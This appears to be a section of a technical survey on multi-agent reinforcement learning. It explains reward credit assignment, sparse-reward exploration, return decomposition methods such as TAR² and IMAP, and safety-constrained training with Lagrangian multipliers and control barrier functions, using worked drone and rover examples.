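Many of these methods eventually turn a norm into a number, and critics object that this hides a contested choice. For example, scoring the traffic controller on total waiting time determines who may be made to wait, without anyone having to defend that decision. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* gives the objection some support, finding that several published approaches do not clearly explain where their moral values come from or how they represent them formally.

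One reply is that the trade-off exists whether or not anyone writes it down. An operator who lets the drones fly accepts some risk of collision, and a stated limit of 1% at least gives others something to dispute. This reply is convincing for limits that an outsider can understand, but much less so for a weight of 180 that an engineer set by raising it until the simulated collisions stopped.

Another response is to postpone the choice. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the reward as a vector with one entry per objective, so the trade-offs stay visible and people can choose among policies that no other policy beats on every objective. But they can choose only among policies that someone has trained, and a list of averages doesn't show who bears the violations or when.

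Logic-based methods can spare the designer from choosing the size of a penalty. Neufeld proves that the size makes no difference to which policies count as compliant, so the designer only has to specify what a violation is. When Neufeld added one line permitting Pac-Man to eat the ghost, the agent went back to eating 0.851 ghosts per game. Anyone can read that line and object to it, which is an advantage over a changed weight. But the norm base also contains a line that counts eating a blue ghost as eating a person, and the contested choice is now in that line. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* recommends that researchers accept that constrained and multi-objective methods are useful, and work on how to represent ethics in those terms. For a traffic authority or a grid operator, that work includes deciding who may write the norm base and who can challenge it.

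## Learning from a reward that comes rarely or late

The agents can't learn from any reward until some episodes score differently from others. If every early episode scores zero, no algorithm can use the reward to distinguish good actions from bad ones. Credit assignment remains a problem even after some episodes succeed.

### Rewards that need several agents at once

Researchers often study the first problem with the multi-rover task, a simulation in which rovers search a flat area for points of interest, such as rocks. The team scores for one only when enough rovers are near it at the same time, and the number required is called the coupling factor.

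Suppose each rover, driving at random, is near a particular rock at 5% of steps, independently of the others. With a coupling factor of 1, a lone rover scores about once in 20 steps. If the rock needs three rovers, a team of exactly three scores once in 8,000 steps. A team of six would score about once in 450 steps if the rock still needs three rovers, but once in 64 million if it needs all six.

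Learning can make these odds worse. A rover that reaches the rock alone earns nothing, and if it is penalized for the energy it uses, the trip leaves it with a net loss. Each rover therefore learns to drive less. When each rover is near the rock at only 1% of steps, three of them meet there once in a million steps.

Bui and colleagues calculate how quickly the learning signal fades in a simplified model of such tasks. Each agent makes one yes-or-no decision, and the team succeeds if every member of some group decides yes. An agent's yes raises the chance of success and its no lowers it. The variance of that chance over the agent's own random choices, added up over all agents, measures how much the outcome reveals about individual decisions. If success needs one group of $k$ agents, each of which says yes with probability $\rho$, the total is

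$$k\,\rho^{2k-1}(1-\rho).$$

With $\rho = 0.2$, it falls steeply:

| Agents that must act together | Chance of success | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.013 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.0008 |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 0.000002 |

Going from one agent to three makes success 25 times rarer and the signal about 200 times weaker. For a given chance of success, the lower bound that Bui and colleagues prove depends on the size of the groups and how much the agents explore, but not separately on the size of the team. In this model, at least, tight coupling is a bigger obstacle than a large team.

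### Exploring as a team

A common way to handle sparse rewards is to give agents a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. But if each agent's bonus depends only on what is new to that agent, the team may never try the combinations of actions that lead to the reward.

With a bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times a situation has occurred, rover C earns an individual bonus of 0.05 for another visit to the rock, which it has visited 400 times. Rovers A and B are also at the rock, and all three have been there together only once, so the joint bonus is 1. If C had stayed at the base while A and B were at the rock, which has happened 100 times, the joint bonus would have been 0.1. C's contribution to the team's exploration is the difference, 0.9, which is 18 times its individual bonus.

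Counterfactual conditional likelihood rewards, a 2026 method that builds on this principle, score an agent's observation by what it adds to the whole team's exploration. Exact counts don't work when rovers move continuously, because no position repeats, so such a method has to estimate how likely a joint observation was.

Novelty bonuses can reward dangerous behaviour in physical equipment. Drones rarely fly within a few centimetres of each other, so their joint observation is novel when they do, and the bonus is high just before a collision. Engineers can confine this kind of exploration to a simulator, or use a lower-level controller to keep the drones apart while they explore.

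### Easier tasks first

A curriculum makes early success likely and then raises the difficulty. In the rover task, the designer can start with a coupling factor of 1 and later raise it to 3. If each rover learns to reach the rock and is there at 30% of steps, three independent rovers will meet there at 2.7% of steps, or once in 37, instead of once in 8,000.

This works only if the agents learn something from the easy task that they need for the hard one. When one rover is enough for each rock, the best plan is to spread out, and a team that has learned to do that may be slower to learn to gather at one rock. Changing the starting positions, as Schmid and colleagues did for their delivery robot, avoids this problem because the task stays the same.

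Demonstrations help in a similar way. A scripted controller that succeeds once gives the team a route to the reward. Training can start five steps before the end of that route, then ten, then twenty, so that the reward is always within reach. Or the agents can first imitate the demonstrator and then improve through reinforcement learning. In both cases, the team learns mostly about situations near the demonstrated route. For example, if the demonstrator always kept a wide margin between vehicles, its demonstrations don't show how to recover from a narrow one.

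### Which agent made the difference

Once the team succeeds now and then, every agent receives the same score, including those that did nothing useful. Difference rewards replace the team score $G$ with the difference that one agent made:

$$D_i = G(s, \mathbf{a}) - G(s, (\mathbf{a}_{-i}, c_i)),$$

where $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ stands for the teammates' actions and $c_i$ is a default action for agent $i$, such as staying at the base. The subtracted term does not depend on what agent $i$ actually did. Any change of action that raises $D_i$ therefore raises $G$ by the same amount, so the agent cannot gain at the team's expense.

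If a rock worth 10 points needs three rovers and exactly three are there, each has a difference reward of 10, because the team would score nothing without that rover. A rover waiting there alone gets 0, just as it would from the team score, so difference rewards do not help a team find its first success.

They also require evaluating $G$ for events that did not happen. A simulator can rerun the step once for each of seven drones, but nobody can rerun the last minute on a real power grid with one controller switched off.

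COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients) estimates the comparison with a learned critic instead. The critic predicts the team's return $Q(s, \mathbf{a})$ for any joint action, and COMA compares the chosen action with what the agent would have done on average:

$$A_i = Q(s, \mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a'} \pi_i(a' \mid h_i)\, Q(s, (\mathbf{a}_{-i}, a')).$$

Suppose a drone stays with probability 0.5, goes left with 0.3 and goes right with 0.2. With its teammates' actions fixed, the critic predicts team returns of 4, 6 and 1 for these choices. The average weighted by these probabilities is $2 + 1.8 + 0.2 = 4$, so going left has an advantage of +2 and going right −3. Training makes the drone more likely to go left, regardless of how well its teammates did.

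The critic has to make accurate predictions about actions the team did not take, and it has to learn them from the same late reward as the agents. *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) therefore classes difference rewards, COMA and QMIX as methods for assigning credit between agents, which may not suit sparse or delayed rewards.

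The shared signal slows learning because the part of the team's advantage that an agent's teammates caused is noise when the algorithm updates that agent's policy. If five drones contribute independently and equally to the variation in the score, only a fifth of the signal's variance comes from the drone whose policy is being updated.

### Extra rewards that cancel out

Designers can shorten the delay by adding rewards for progress, but this may change which policy is best. For example, a drone rewarded for picking up its battery may keep dropping it and picking it up again.

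Potential-based shaping prevents this. The designer picks a potential function $\Phi(s)$, a guess at how promising each state is, and adds to each step's reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted sum telescopes, meaning that each potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

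If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of every episode, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agents cannot influence the starting state, so all policies gain or lose the same amount.

In the drone task, let the potential be minus half the distance to the nearest target, with no discounting. A drone that moves from 10 cells away to 9 earns 0.5 at once. If it moves back, it loses the 0.5, so flying in circles earns nothing. The drone doesn't need to see the target to receive this reward, because the simulator computes it from the targets' positions.

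Without the final reset to zero, a drone that ends the mission 1 cell from a target keeps 4.5 points more than one that ends 10 cells away, even though neither has captured anything.

Kapoor and colleagues cite a theorem that, in any $n$-player game where each agent has its own potential, potential-based shaping preserves every Nash equilibrium and creates no new ones. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Any other form of shaping changes the equilibria in at least one game.

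That guarantee is limited, because a Nash equilibrium can be a poor outcome. When a rock needs three rovers and driving costs energy, everyone staying at the base is an equilibrium, since no rover gains by setting out alone. Potential-based shaping preserves this equilibrium. A good potential may still guide training to the better one, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

### Splitting the return over time

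A hand-written potential requires the designer to know what progress looks like, whereas return decomposition learns it from completed episodes. *Agent-Time Attention for Sparse Rewards Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (She, Gupta and Kochenderfer, 2022) describes how RUDDER, the best-known method, does this. A network first learns to predict the final return from the observations and actions so far. The reward at each time step is then the change in that prediction.

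Suppose a mission ends with a return of 100:

| After step | Predicted return | Reward for the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 65 | 45 |
| 4 | 60 | −5 |
| 5 | 100 | 40 |

The rewards again add up to 100, but the agent now learns immediately that something good happened at step 3. The method does not show whether the action was the cause. If a gust of wind blew the drone towards the target at that step, the prediction would still jump and the action would get the credit.

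Randomized return decomposition fits a reward for each step directly. A network predicts step rewards $\hat r$, and training adjusts them until they add up to the return. To avoid processing whole episodes, it samples a random set $I$ of $K$ steps out of $T$ and scales up their sum:

$$\Big(R - \frac{T}{K}\sum_{t \in I} \hat r(s_t, a_t)\Big)^2.$$

If 20 steps sampled from a 200-step mission have predicted rewards that sum to 9, the estimate for the whole mission is 90. If the true return is 100, the error is 10. The loss is smallest when the estimate is right on average and varies little from sample to sample, so the method tends to spread credit evenly across steps. This makes learning more stable, but other steps then share the credit for a single decisive action.

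She and colleagues show what goes wrong when a method splits the return over time but not between agents. Two agents move along a line of 13 positions, where one coin appears at a time. A coin adds 0.25 to the team's score if one agent reaches it alone and 1 if both reach it together. The team learns its score only after 200 steps. Collecting a coin together is better if it takes less than four times as long as collecting one alone.

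Partway through training with a RUDDER-style team reward, each agent lazily collected the coins in its own half of the line. Agent-Time Attention, the method She and colleagues propose, predicts a return for each agent and rewards the agent with the change in that prediction. Agents trained this way moved together along the whole line. Both methods eventually reached similar solutions, but Agent-Time Attention did so much faster. Shared rewards tend to make agents lazy, but She and colleagues warn that purely individual rewards tend to make them selfish, so their method includes a weight that balances the two.

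### AREL, STAS and TAR²

AREL, STAS and TAR² extend return decomposition to larger teams. All three use attention, a network component that learns how much weight to give each item in a sequence when processing the others.

AREL first applies attention over time to find which moments in the episode affected one another. It then applies attention across agents to find which teammates are relevant to each agent. It uses the result to predict a team reward for every step, and training fits the sum of these rewards to the episode's return. The agents get feedback earlier, but they all still receive the same reward.

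STAS also splits each step's reward among the agents, using the Shapley value from game theory. This value averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the team could have assembled. The table compares the Shapley value with difference rewards for a 10-point rock that needs two of the team's three rovers.

| Rovers at the rock | Team score | Difference reward for each rover there | Shapley value for each rover there |
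|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 3.33 |

Shapley values always add up to the team score, whereas difference rewards can add up to more than the team score, or fall to zero when the team has one more rover than it needs. Computing Shapley values exactly requires evaluating every subset of the team, which means 128 subsets for seven drones and over a million for twenty, so STAS approximates them with its attention network.

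TAR² (temporal-agent reward redistribution) builds on AREL's network. It gives each agent a share of the return at each step:

$$r_{i,t} = w^{\text{agent}}_{i,t} \times w^{\text{time}}_t \times R.$$

The time weights add up to 1 over the episode, and the agent weights add up to 1 at each step. If the return is 100, step 40 has a time weight of 0.05, and drone 2 has an agent weight of 0.4 at step 40, drone 2 receives $0.4 \times 0.05 \times 100 = 2$ points for that step.

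In earlier methods, the network has to learn to make the shares add up to the return, so the total may be inexact. Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025), in *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead use a fixed calculation to normalise the network's raw scores, so the total is exact even when the scores are poor. They argue that this makes their method, TAR², a valid form of potential-based shaping, which preserves the optimal policy even if the model is inaccurate.

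### Whether the split keeps the best policy

One decision is enough to test that claim. Agent 1 chooses between actions A and B, and agent 2 has no choice.

| Action | Team return | Agent 1's weight | Agent 1's share | Agent 2's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.3 | 3 | 7 |
| B | 8 | 0.6 | 4.8 | 3.2 |

The shares add up to the team return in both rows, as the method requires. The team is better off with A, but an agent that maximises its own share picks B.

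The 2024 paper also claims that policy updates under TAR² and under the original reward point in the same direction, but here they do not. If agent 1 chooses A with probability $p$, the team's expected return rises by 2 for each unit of $p$, while agent 1's expected share falls by 1.8.

The shaping argument fails because agent 1's shares do not meet the shaping theorem's condition on the potential. Without discounting, the shares can be differences of a potential only if that potential is their running total, so it must rise by 3 after A and by 4.8 after B. But shaping is harmless only when the potential returns to the same value at the end of every episode. Agent 1's shares would then have to add up to the same total in every episode, which they cannot do when the return varies. The theorem also assumes that agents receive the extra reward on top of the original one. If agent 1 received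 the full team return plus its share, it would compare 13 for A with 12.8 for B and choose A. If the weight for B were 0.7, the total for B would be 13.6 and agent 1 would choose B.

The optimal policy does survive under any of these assumptions:

- Each agent's total share is a fixed positive fraction of the return, whatever the agents do. With a weight of 0.3 for both actions, agent 1 compares 3 with 2.4 and picks A.
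- The weights vary too little to reverse the order. Agent 1 still picks A if B's weight is below 0.375.
- The agents jointly maximise the sum of all shares, which is the team return.

The first and third assumptions remove most of the reason for splitting the return between agents. The second depends on the accuracy of the learned weights, a dependence Kapoor and colleagues set out to remove. Exact normalisation guarantees that the rewards add up to the return, but not what each agent will prefer. This matters because Kapoor and colleagues recommend TAR² partly for letting designers train each agent on its own rewards with an ordinary single-agent algorithm.

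With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a point of reward received at the first step counts 7.4 times as much as one received at step 199. If the time weights put the credit early for one strategy and late for another, discounting can make the first look better even when both bring the same return.

Difference rewards pass the two-action test because the subtracted term is the same for A and B, so agent 1 gains 2 points by choosing A. But they require a reliable estimate of what would have happened otherwise. An imperfect split can still be useful, since a team may learn more from a slightly biased reward that arrives promptly than from an exact one it almost never sees. However, a designer who must preserve the team's original objective should not rely on such a split to do so.

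### Ranking episodes instead of splitting a score

IMAP, Bui and colleagues' method, requires only that better episodes get higher scores, not that the step rewards add up to the return. It takes its reward model from O-MAPL, a method for learning from logged data, and adapts it to a team that is still collecting experience.

Training repeats four steps.

The algorithm stores the team's completed episodes in a buffer, compares pairs of them by final outcome, and discards ties. If a task reports only wins and losses, a usable pair needs one win and one loss, so a team that never wins provides no comparisons. If 1% of episodes are wins, about 2% of random pairs are usable.

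**The algorithm fits a score to the rankings.** Each agent has two small networks, one that values its current observation and action, $q_i$, and one that values its observation alone, $v_i$. The agent's reward for a step is the difference between the first value now and the discounted second value at the next step. Weights $\alpha_i$ that add up to 1 combine these into a team reward:

$$\hat R = \sum_i \alpha_i\, r_i, \quad \text{where} \quad r_i = q_i(o_i, a_i) - \gamma\, v_i(o_i')$$

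and $o_i'$ is what agent $i$ observes at the next step.

The discounted sum of the team rewards is the episode's score $\hat F$, and the model's probability that episode 1 beat episode 2 is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat F_1 - \hat F_2)}}.$$

A one-point lead means a 73% probability of being ranked higher. Training raises the probability of the observed rankings and penalizes large step rewards to limit their scale.

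The rankings alone do not determine how to divide the value between $q$ and $v$, so the algorithm fits the $v$ networks with a separate loss. This loss penalizes an estimate that is too low much more than one that is too high, which pulls the team's combined $v$ towards the higher of its combined $q$ values. For an error of two units on the loss's own scale, the penalty is 4.4 if the estimate is too low and 1.1 if it is too high.

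**Each agent updates its policy.** IMAP freezes the reward model and runs a PPO update as in MAPPO, except that each agent uses its own reward. Suppose drone 1 has $\alpha_1 = 0.6$, $q_1 = 1.2$ and a next value of 1.0, while drone 2 has $\alpha_2 = 0.4$, $q_2 = 0.5$ and a next value of 0.9. With $\gamma = 0.99$, their rewards are 0.21 and −0.39, and the team reward is −0.03. A shared signal would mildly discourage both drones, whereas IMAP encourages drone 1 and discourages drone 2. The full calculation also adds the same critic term to both drones and sums over later steps. The weight $\alpha_i$ scales the size of each agent's update.

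### How far local credit can stray

The weighted local signals add up exactly to the team signal, but the policy updates they produce can differ from those the team signal produces. Drone 1's action changes the situations that drone 2 will face later, and drone 1's own reward leaves out the effect on drone 2's rewards.

Bui and colleagues bound the resulting error. For each agent, they take the average of $q_i$ over the actions its current policy would choose and subtract $v_i$. If this gap is the same in every state, it does no harm. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest amount by which any agent's gap varies between states at the same step. For an episode of $H$ steps, the local update direction $g_L$ then differs from the true gradient of the learned team score by at most

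$$\|g_L - \nabla J_{\hat R}\| \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} \sum_{t=1}^{H-1} \gamma^t.$$

The left side measures the largest error in the predicted gain from a policy change of standard size. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 200$, the sum is 85.6, so the bound is about $43\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the error could be as large as 4.3. If the true gradient, measured the same way, is smaller than 4.3, the bound does not rule out an update in the wrong direction. Bui and colleagues also show that no constant smaller than one half would hold for every game.

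The bound compares the update with the *learned* score, so it doesn't show whether that score reflects the real outcome. It also applies only to full returns, where the trace parameter $\lambda$ equals 1. This parameter sets how far ahead each advantage estimate extends before relying on the critic. The experiments used $\lambda = 0.95$, where the gap between the shared critic and each agent's $v_i$ adds a further error. Bui and colleagues give an exact formula for the total error, but no simple bound.

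They checked the formula on a small relay task with two agents and four decisions. In ten trained models, they shifted the agents' $q$ and $v$ values in ways that left the team reward, the policy and the critic unchanged. The update directions still changed, by 0.115 on a normalised scale when they shifted only $q$ and by 0.006 when they shifted both. The ratio between these changes is 19, which matches the formula's prediction for $\lambda = 0.95$. An engineer who monitors only the learned team reward would miss an error in how IMAP credits individual agents.

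### Results in games and simulated robots

Bui and colleagues tested IMAP on SMACv2, a set of StarCraft battles, where the only reward was +1 or −1 at the end of each battle. They also used MAMuJoCo, in which several agents each control part of a simulated robot's body, and withheld the robot's accumulated reward until the end of the episode. Each method had 10 million steps and five training runs. The table gives average win rates in percent for four of the nine battles, and average returns for the four robots.

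| Task | MAPPO on the final reward | Learned reward network, shared signal | IMAP, shared signal | IMAP, local signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss, 5 against 5 | 0.0 | 27.0 | 43.5 | **44.0** |
| Protoss, 10 against 11 | 0.0 | 15.7 | 22.0 | **23.1** |
| Terran, 5 against 5 | 32.0 | 38.1 | 45.3 | **46.8** |
| Zerg, 10 against 11 | 4.6 | 8.7 | 14.4 | **17.2** |
| Hopper | 189 | 296 | 296 | **361** |
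| Reacher | −489 | −358 | −317 | **−182** |
| HalfCheetah | 1,824 | 2,479 | 3,329 | **3,854** |
| Swimmer | 16.3 | 29.8 | 31.9 | **34.0** |

IMAP with local signals had the highest average on all nine battles and all four robots. In the battles, most of the improvement over the plain reward network came from the way IMAP builds its reward, which added 2.7 to 16.6 percentage points. The local signals added another 0.5 to 3.7 points, often less than the spread between training runs. They helped more on the robots, especially Hopper and Reacher. Each configuration learned from its own data, so the comparisons do not isolate the effect of any one change.

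The reward model was also better at its immediate task, ranking episodes. It correctly ranked 89% of the pairs of Hopper episodes that it had not seen in training, compared with 81% for the plain reward network.

On SMACLite, a lighter imitation of the StarCraft battles, IMAP can be compared with the methods that split the return. IMAP had the highest average on two of three scenarios, and TAR² had the highest on the third, 3s5z. IMAP beat AREL on all three. Kapoor and colleagues report that TAR² learned faster than strong baselines and finished with higher performance, both on SMACLite and on Google Research Football, a simulated football game. TAR² was evidently useful there despite the flaw in its optimality argument.

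None of these benchmarks tests safety. A lost battle or a fallen robot affects only the score, and the results don't include counts of collisions or other violations. Task performance was also modest, since the best average win rate in the nine battles was 46.8%.

### When the learned reward favours a step towards an accident

A learned dense reward credits whatever tends to come before success, and in some tasks that includes whatever comes before an accident.

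Suppose two drones pass within a metre of each other in 400 of 1,000 training missions, because the direct route to the targets brings them close. These missions succeed 90% of the time and the others 60%, so the overall success rate is 72%. If success is worth 100 points, a model's prediction of the return rises from 72 to 90 when the drones close in, and a RUDDER-style reward gives 18 points for the close pass. If one close pass in 500 ends in a collision, there is a 45% chance that the 400 missions include no collisions, in which case the data contain no evidence against close passes. Training on this reward makes close passes more common, and if there are ten per mission, about 2% of missions end in a collision.

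TAR² can do the same in another way. Its weights are never negative, so when a mission ends well, even a manoeuvre that missed a teammate by centimetres can't receive a negative share of the reward. The policy update can still discourage the manoeuvre if its share is smaller than the critic expected, but nothing marks it as dangerous.

Ranking has another weakness when accidents are rare but severe. Bui and colleagues note that ordering episodes discards the size of the differences between them, so a model that ranks well may still be poorly calibrated to the true outcome. Suppose a risky plan returns 10 in 99% of missions and −1,000 in the rest, while a cautious plan always returns 9. The risky plan averages −0.1 but ranks higher in 99% of comparisons. A model might fit scores of 3 to the risky plan's successes, −5 to its disasters and 1 to the cautious plan. It would then rank every episode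 correctly but give the risky plan the higher average score, 2.9 against 1. The designer cannot fix this by raising the penalty for a disaster, even to −1,000,000, because the rankings would stay the same.

Designers can avoid part of the problem by keeping accidents out of the reward that they redistribute or rank. A simulator records each collision at the step where it happens, along with the drones involved, so this signal is immediate and specific to those drones. Designers can include it at full size in a separate cost with its own limit.

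## Training policies that respect safety constraints

Once collisions are measured separately from reward and have their own limit, the training algorithm needs a rule for how much reward to give up to meet that limit. The simplest approach is to adjust the penalty for collisions during training.

### A price that rises while the limit is broken

The Lagrangian method turns a constrained Markov game back into a single score:

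$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big).$$

The multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ is the price of each unit of cost above the budget $d$. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and updating the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d)\}.$$

Suppose the limit is 0.1 collisions per mission, $\eta$ is 10 and the penalty $\lambda$ is 20. If the team averages 0.5 collisions per mission, $\lambda$ rises to 24. If the average later drops to 0.04, $\lambda$ falls by 0.6, and the team can take slightly more risk again.

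MAPPO-Lagrangian adds a weighted penalty for constraint violations to MAPPO. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the method as easy to implement and quick to compute on most tasks, but without a guarantee that hard constraints hold. The penalty's weight increases only after the team has exceeded the safety limit, so violations occur during training, which should therefore be done in a simulator.

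### When the permitted cost is zero

The limit $d$ for collisions is usually zero. Costs can't be negative, so $J_c - d$ can't be negative either, and $\lambda$ can never fall. One unlucky batch of missions that averages 3 collisions permanently adds 30 to $\lambda$, even if a lower value was already enough to make safety optimal. When $\lambda$ is 500, a single collision outweighs five completed missions, so policy updates vary widely depending on whether a batch contains a collision.

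Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control*, found this problem with MAPPO-Lagrangian. The official code updates the multiplier with a learning rate of only $10^{-7}$, so it acts almost as a fixed penalty, and the results depended on its starting value. They raised the learning rate to 0.1, the smallest value at which the algorithm did not ignore safety. Training then became erratic, with many spikes in both task performance and safety.

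### Dividing the blame for a shared violation

A shared cost has the same credit-assignment problem as a shared reward. *SafeDiSTL* gives the example of three robots carrying one payload towards an obstacle. One robot should push sideways while the other two keep going, but if all three receive the same penalty, their corrections conflict and the team gets stuck.

The method measures how far the payload intrudes into the forbidden zone at each step. When an intrusion is deeper than any before it, the step's cost is the increase over the previous maximum; otherwise the cost is zero. Intrusions of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5 thus have costs of 0.2, 0 and 0.3, which add up to the worst intrusion. The method then uses a differentiable simulator to calculate how strongly each robot's action affected the worst violation of the episode. It sets the robots' costs in proportion to these sensitivities, keeping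 their average equal to the team cost. If the sensitivities at the third step are 4, 1 and 1, the robots' costs are 0.6, 0.15 and 0.15, which average 0.3. The method still updates the multiplier using the undivided team cost.

In simulated transport tasks, this raised the rate of safe, successful missions to between 1.6 and 5.1 times that of constrained baselines. However, the sensitivities measure only the size of a robot's influence, not its direction, so a robot that pushed hard away from the obstacle can receive a large share of the cost.

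### MACPO: small steps inside the limit

MACPO checks the predicted cost of each policy update before making it. Agents update one after another, and each takes account of the new policies of those before it when it estimates its effect on the reward. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the practical update for agent $i$ as

$$\max_{\Delta}\ g_i^\top \Delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_i + b_i^\top \Delta \le 0, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H_i\, \Delta \le \delta.$$

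Here $\Delta$ is the change in the agent's policy parameters, $g_i$ is the reward gradient, $b_i$ is the cost gradient, and $c_i$ is the current cost minus its limit. The last condition defines a trust region, which limits how far the policy can move. It limits an approximation of the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

Suppose a policy has two parameters, the reward gradient is $g = (1, 1)$, and the cost gradient is $b = (1, 0)$. The cost is 0.1 below its limit, and the trust region allows a step of length 0.2. The best step for reward alone is (0.141, 0.141), which would raise the cost by 0.141 and break the limit. MACPO instead takes the step (0.1, 0.173), which raises the cost just to its limit and achieves 97% of the predicted reward gain of the first step.

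*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* proves that an idealised version never lowers the expected return and satisfies every cost limit at every iteration. The proof relies on a bound on the cost after all agents have updated:

$$J_c^i(\text{new}) \le J_c^i(\text{old}) + L_c^i + \nu \sum_{h} D_{KL}^{\max}(\pi^h, \bar\pi^h), \qquad \nu = \frac{4\gamma \max|A_c^i|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

$L_c^i$ is the predicted change in cost from agent $i$'s own update, and the sum covers all agents' policy changes. The guarantee holds only if the starting policy already meets the limits and the largest policy change in any state is known exactly.

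The guarantee also requires tiny steps. If $\gamma = 0.99$ and the largest cost advantage $A_c^i$ is 1, then $\nu$ is 39,600. With 0.1 of the budget left and no predicted change in cost, the divergences must add up to no more than 0.0000025. If each of five drones chooses between two actions with equal probability, it can then change those probabilities by only about 0.05 percentage points per update. Under the same limit, raising one action's probability from 50% to 90% would take more than 900 updates. The practical algorithm takes larger steps, so it loses this guarantee.

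### Why an average is too weak

Both methods limit only an average, which is an even weaker test when the constraint value can be negative, as with a safety margin. Suppose the value is −1 in 99 states, which are comfortably safe, and +50 in one state, which is a serious violation. The average is

$$\frac{99 \times (-1) + 50}{100} = -0.49,$$

so the policy passes a test that requires an average of at most zero. If safe states count as 0 instead, the average is 50/100 = 0.5 and the policy fails. An average of the positive parts can be zero only if the constraint holds with probability 1 over the states the policy visits.

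Zhang and colleagues compared the two conditions on a task in which agents push a package from the inside. Training on the plain average produced an unsafe policy. However, even a zero average of the positive parts covers only states that the policy visits, and a finite sample can miss the rare ones.

### Barrier functions

A collision penalty arrives too late for a drone that can no longer brake. A control barrier function $B(x)$ also limits how quickly the team may approach danger. In discrete time, it must satisfy the following condition: from any state with $B(x) \le 0$, some joint action leads to a next state $x'$ with

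$$B(x') - B(x) + \alpha(B(x)) \le 0.$$

The function $\alpha$ is increasing, with $\alpha(0) = 0$ and $\alpha(-r) > -r$ for every positive $r$. With $\alpha(r) = 0.3r$, the condition becomes $B(x') \le 0.7\,B(x)$. If $B$ starts at −1, it may rise to −0.7 and then to −0.49, but it can never go above zero. If $B$ is positive in every unsafe state, the team stays safe for as long as its actions satisfy the condition.

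Such a function usually can't rely only on the distance to the nearest teammate, because two drones may be far apart but approaching each other too fast to stop in time. It also has to account for speed and braking power, which makes it hard to design by hand.

A policy's own future provides one. Let $h(x)$ be positive in unsafe states, and let $V(x)$ be the largest value that $h$ will reach from state $x$ onwards under a fixed policy. For example:

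| Step | $h$ now | Worst value from now on, $V$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| 3 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 5 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

$V$ never increases along the policy's trajectory, because each step only removes a past value from the maximum, so $V(x') - V(x) \le 0$. Where $V(x) \le 0$, the term $\alpha(V(x))$ is also at most zero, so the sum $V(x') - V(x) + \alpha(V(x))$ meets the barrier condition. The policy's own action is therefore the safe action that the definition requires.

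This works for any policy, but a bad one may have few states with $V \le 0$. It also turns the design of a barrier function into a prediction problem, which a critic network can learn to solve from experience. The proof assumes the policy and the environment are deterministic.

### GCBF+: one function for teams of any size

A barrier function defined on the whole team's state works only for a fixed number of agents. In *GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024), each agent evaluates the same function on a graph of the neighbours and obstacles within its sensing range. The function gives less weight to a neighbour near the edge of that range, so its value does not jump when the neighbour leaves. If the function satisfies the barrier conditions exactly, it certifies safety for teams of any size.

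GCBF+ needs a known model of the agents' motion and a nominal controller, which steers each agent to its goal but ignores collisions. During training, it simulates the current policy (for 32 steps in most tasks), labels states by whether they lead to collisions, and fits the barrier function to these labels. An optimiser then finds the safe joint action closest to the nominal one, and the policy network learns to imitate that safe action.

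After training with 8 agents and 8 obstacles, GCBF+ brought more than 98% of agents with simple linear dynamics safely to their goals in simulations with 1,024 agents and 128 obstacles. With nonlinear dynamics, the success rate was lower but still above 55%.

Zhang and colleagues also flew small Crazyflie drones indoors. Six drones swapped places across a circle in 32 trials without colliding. A laptop sent them commands, and an external system tracked their positions. With only 32 trials, the collision rate could still be as high as 9% per trial, at 95% confidence.

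### DGPPO, step by step

DGPPO (Zhang et al., 2025) needs neither a motion model nor a nominal controller. It extends MAPPO, but its tasks have a cost to minimise instead of a reward to maximise.

The team collects experience by running each training task twice, once sampling actions from the policy to explore and once always taking the most likely action. The second run doubles the data needed, but the barrier proof requires a deterministic policy. When the team trained the barrier function on exploratory runs instead, both safety and task cost got worse.

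A network learns the graph barrier function by predicting the worst future constraint value $V(o_i)$ from what agent $i$ observes within its sensing range. An attention mechanism learns to ignore distant neighbours, as in GCBF+.

**Checking each action.** For every exploratory step, the algorithm computes how far the action broke the barrier condition:

$$\hat C_i = \max\{0,\ V(o_i') - V(o_i) + 0.3\,V(o_i)\}.$$

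An action that takes $V$ from −0.5 to −0.4 gives zero. One that takes it to −0.2 instead gives 0.15, so it counts as a violation even without a collision. The algorithm needs no motion model because it observes the next state and estimates the gradient from sampled actions.

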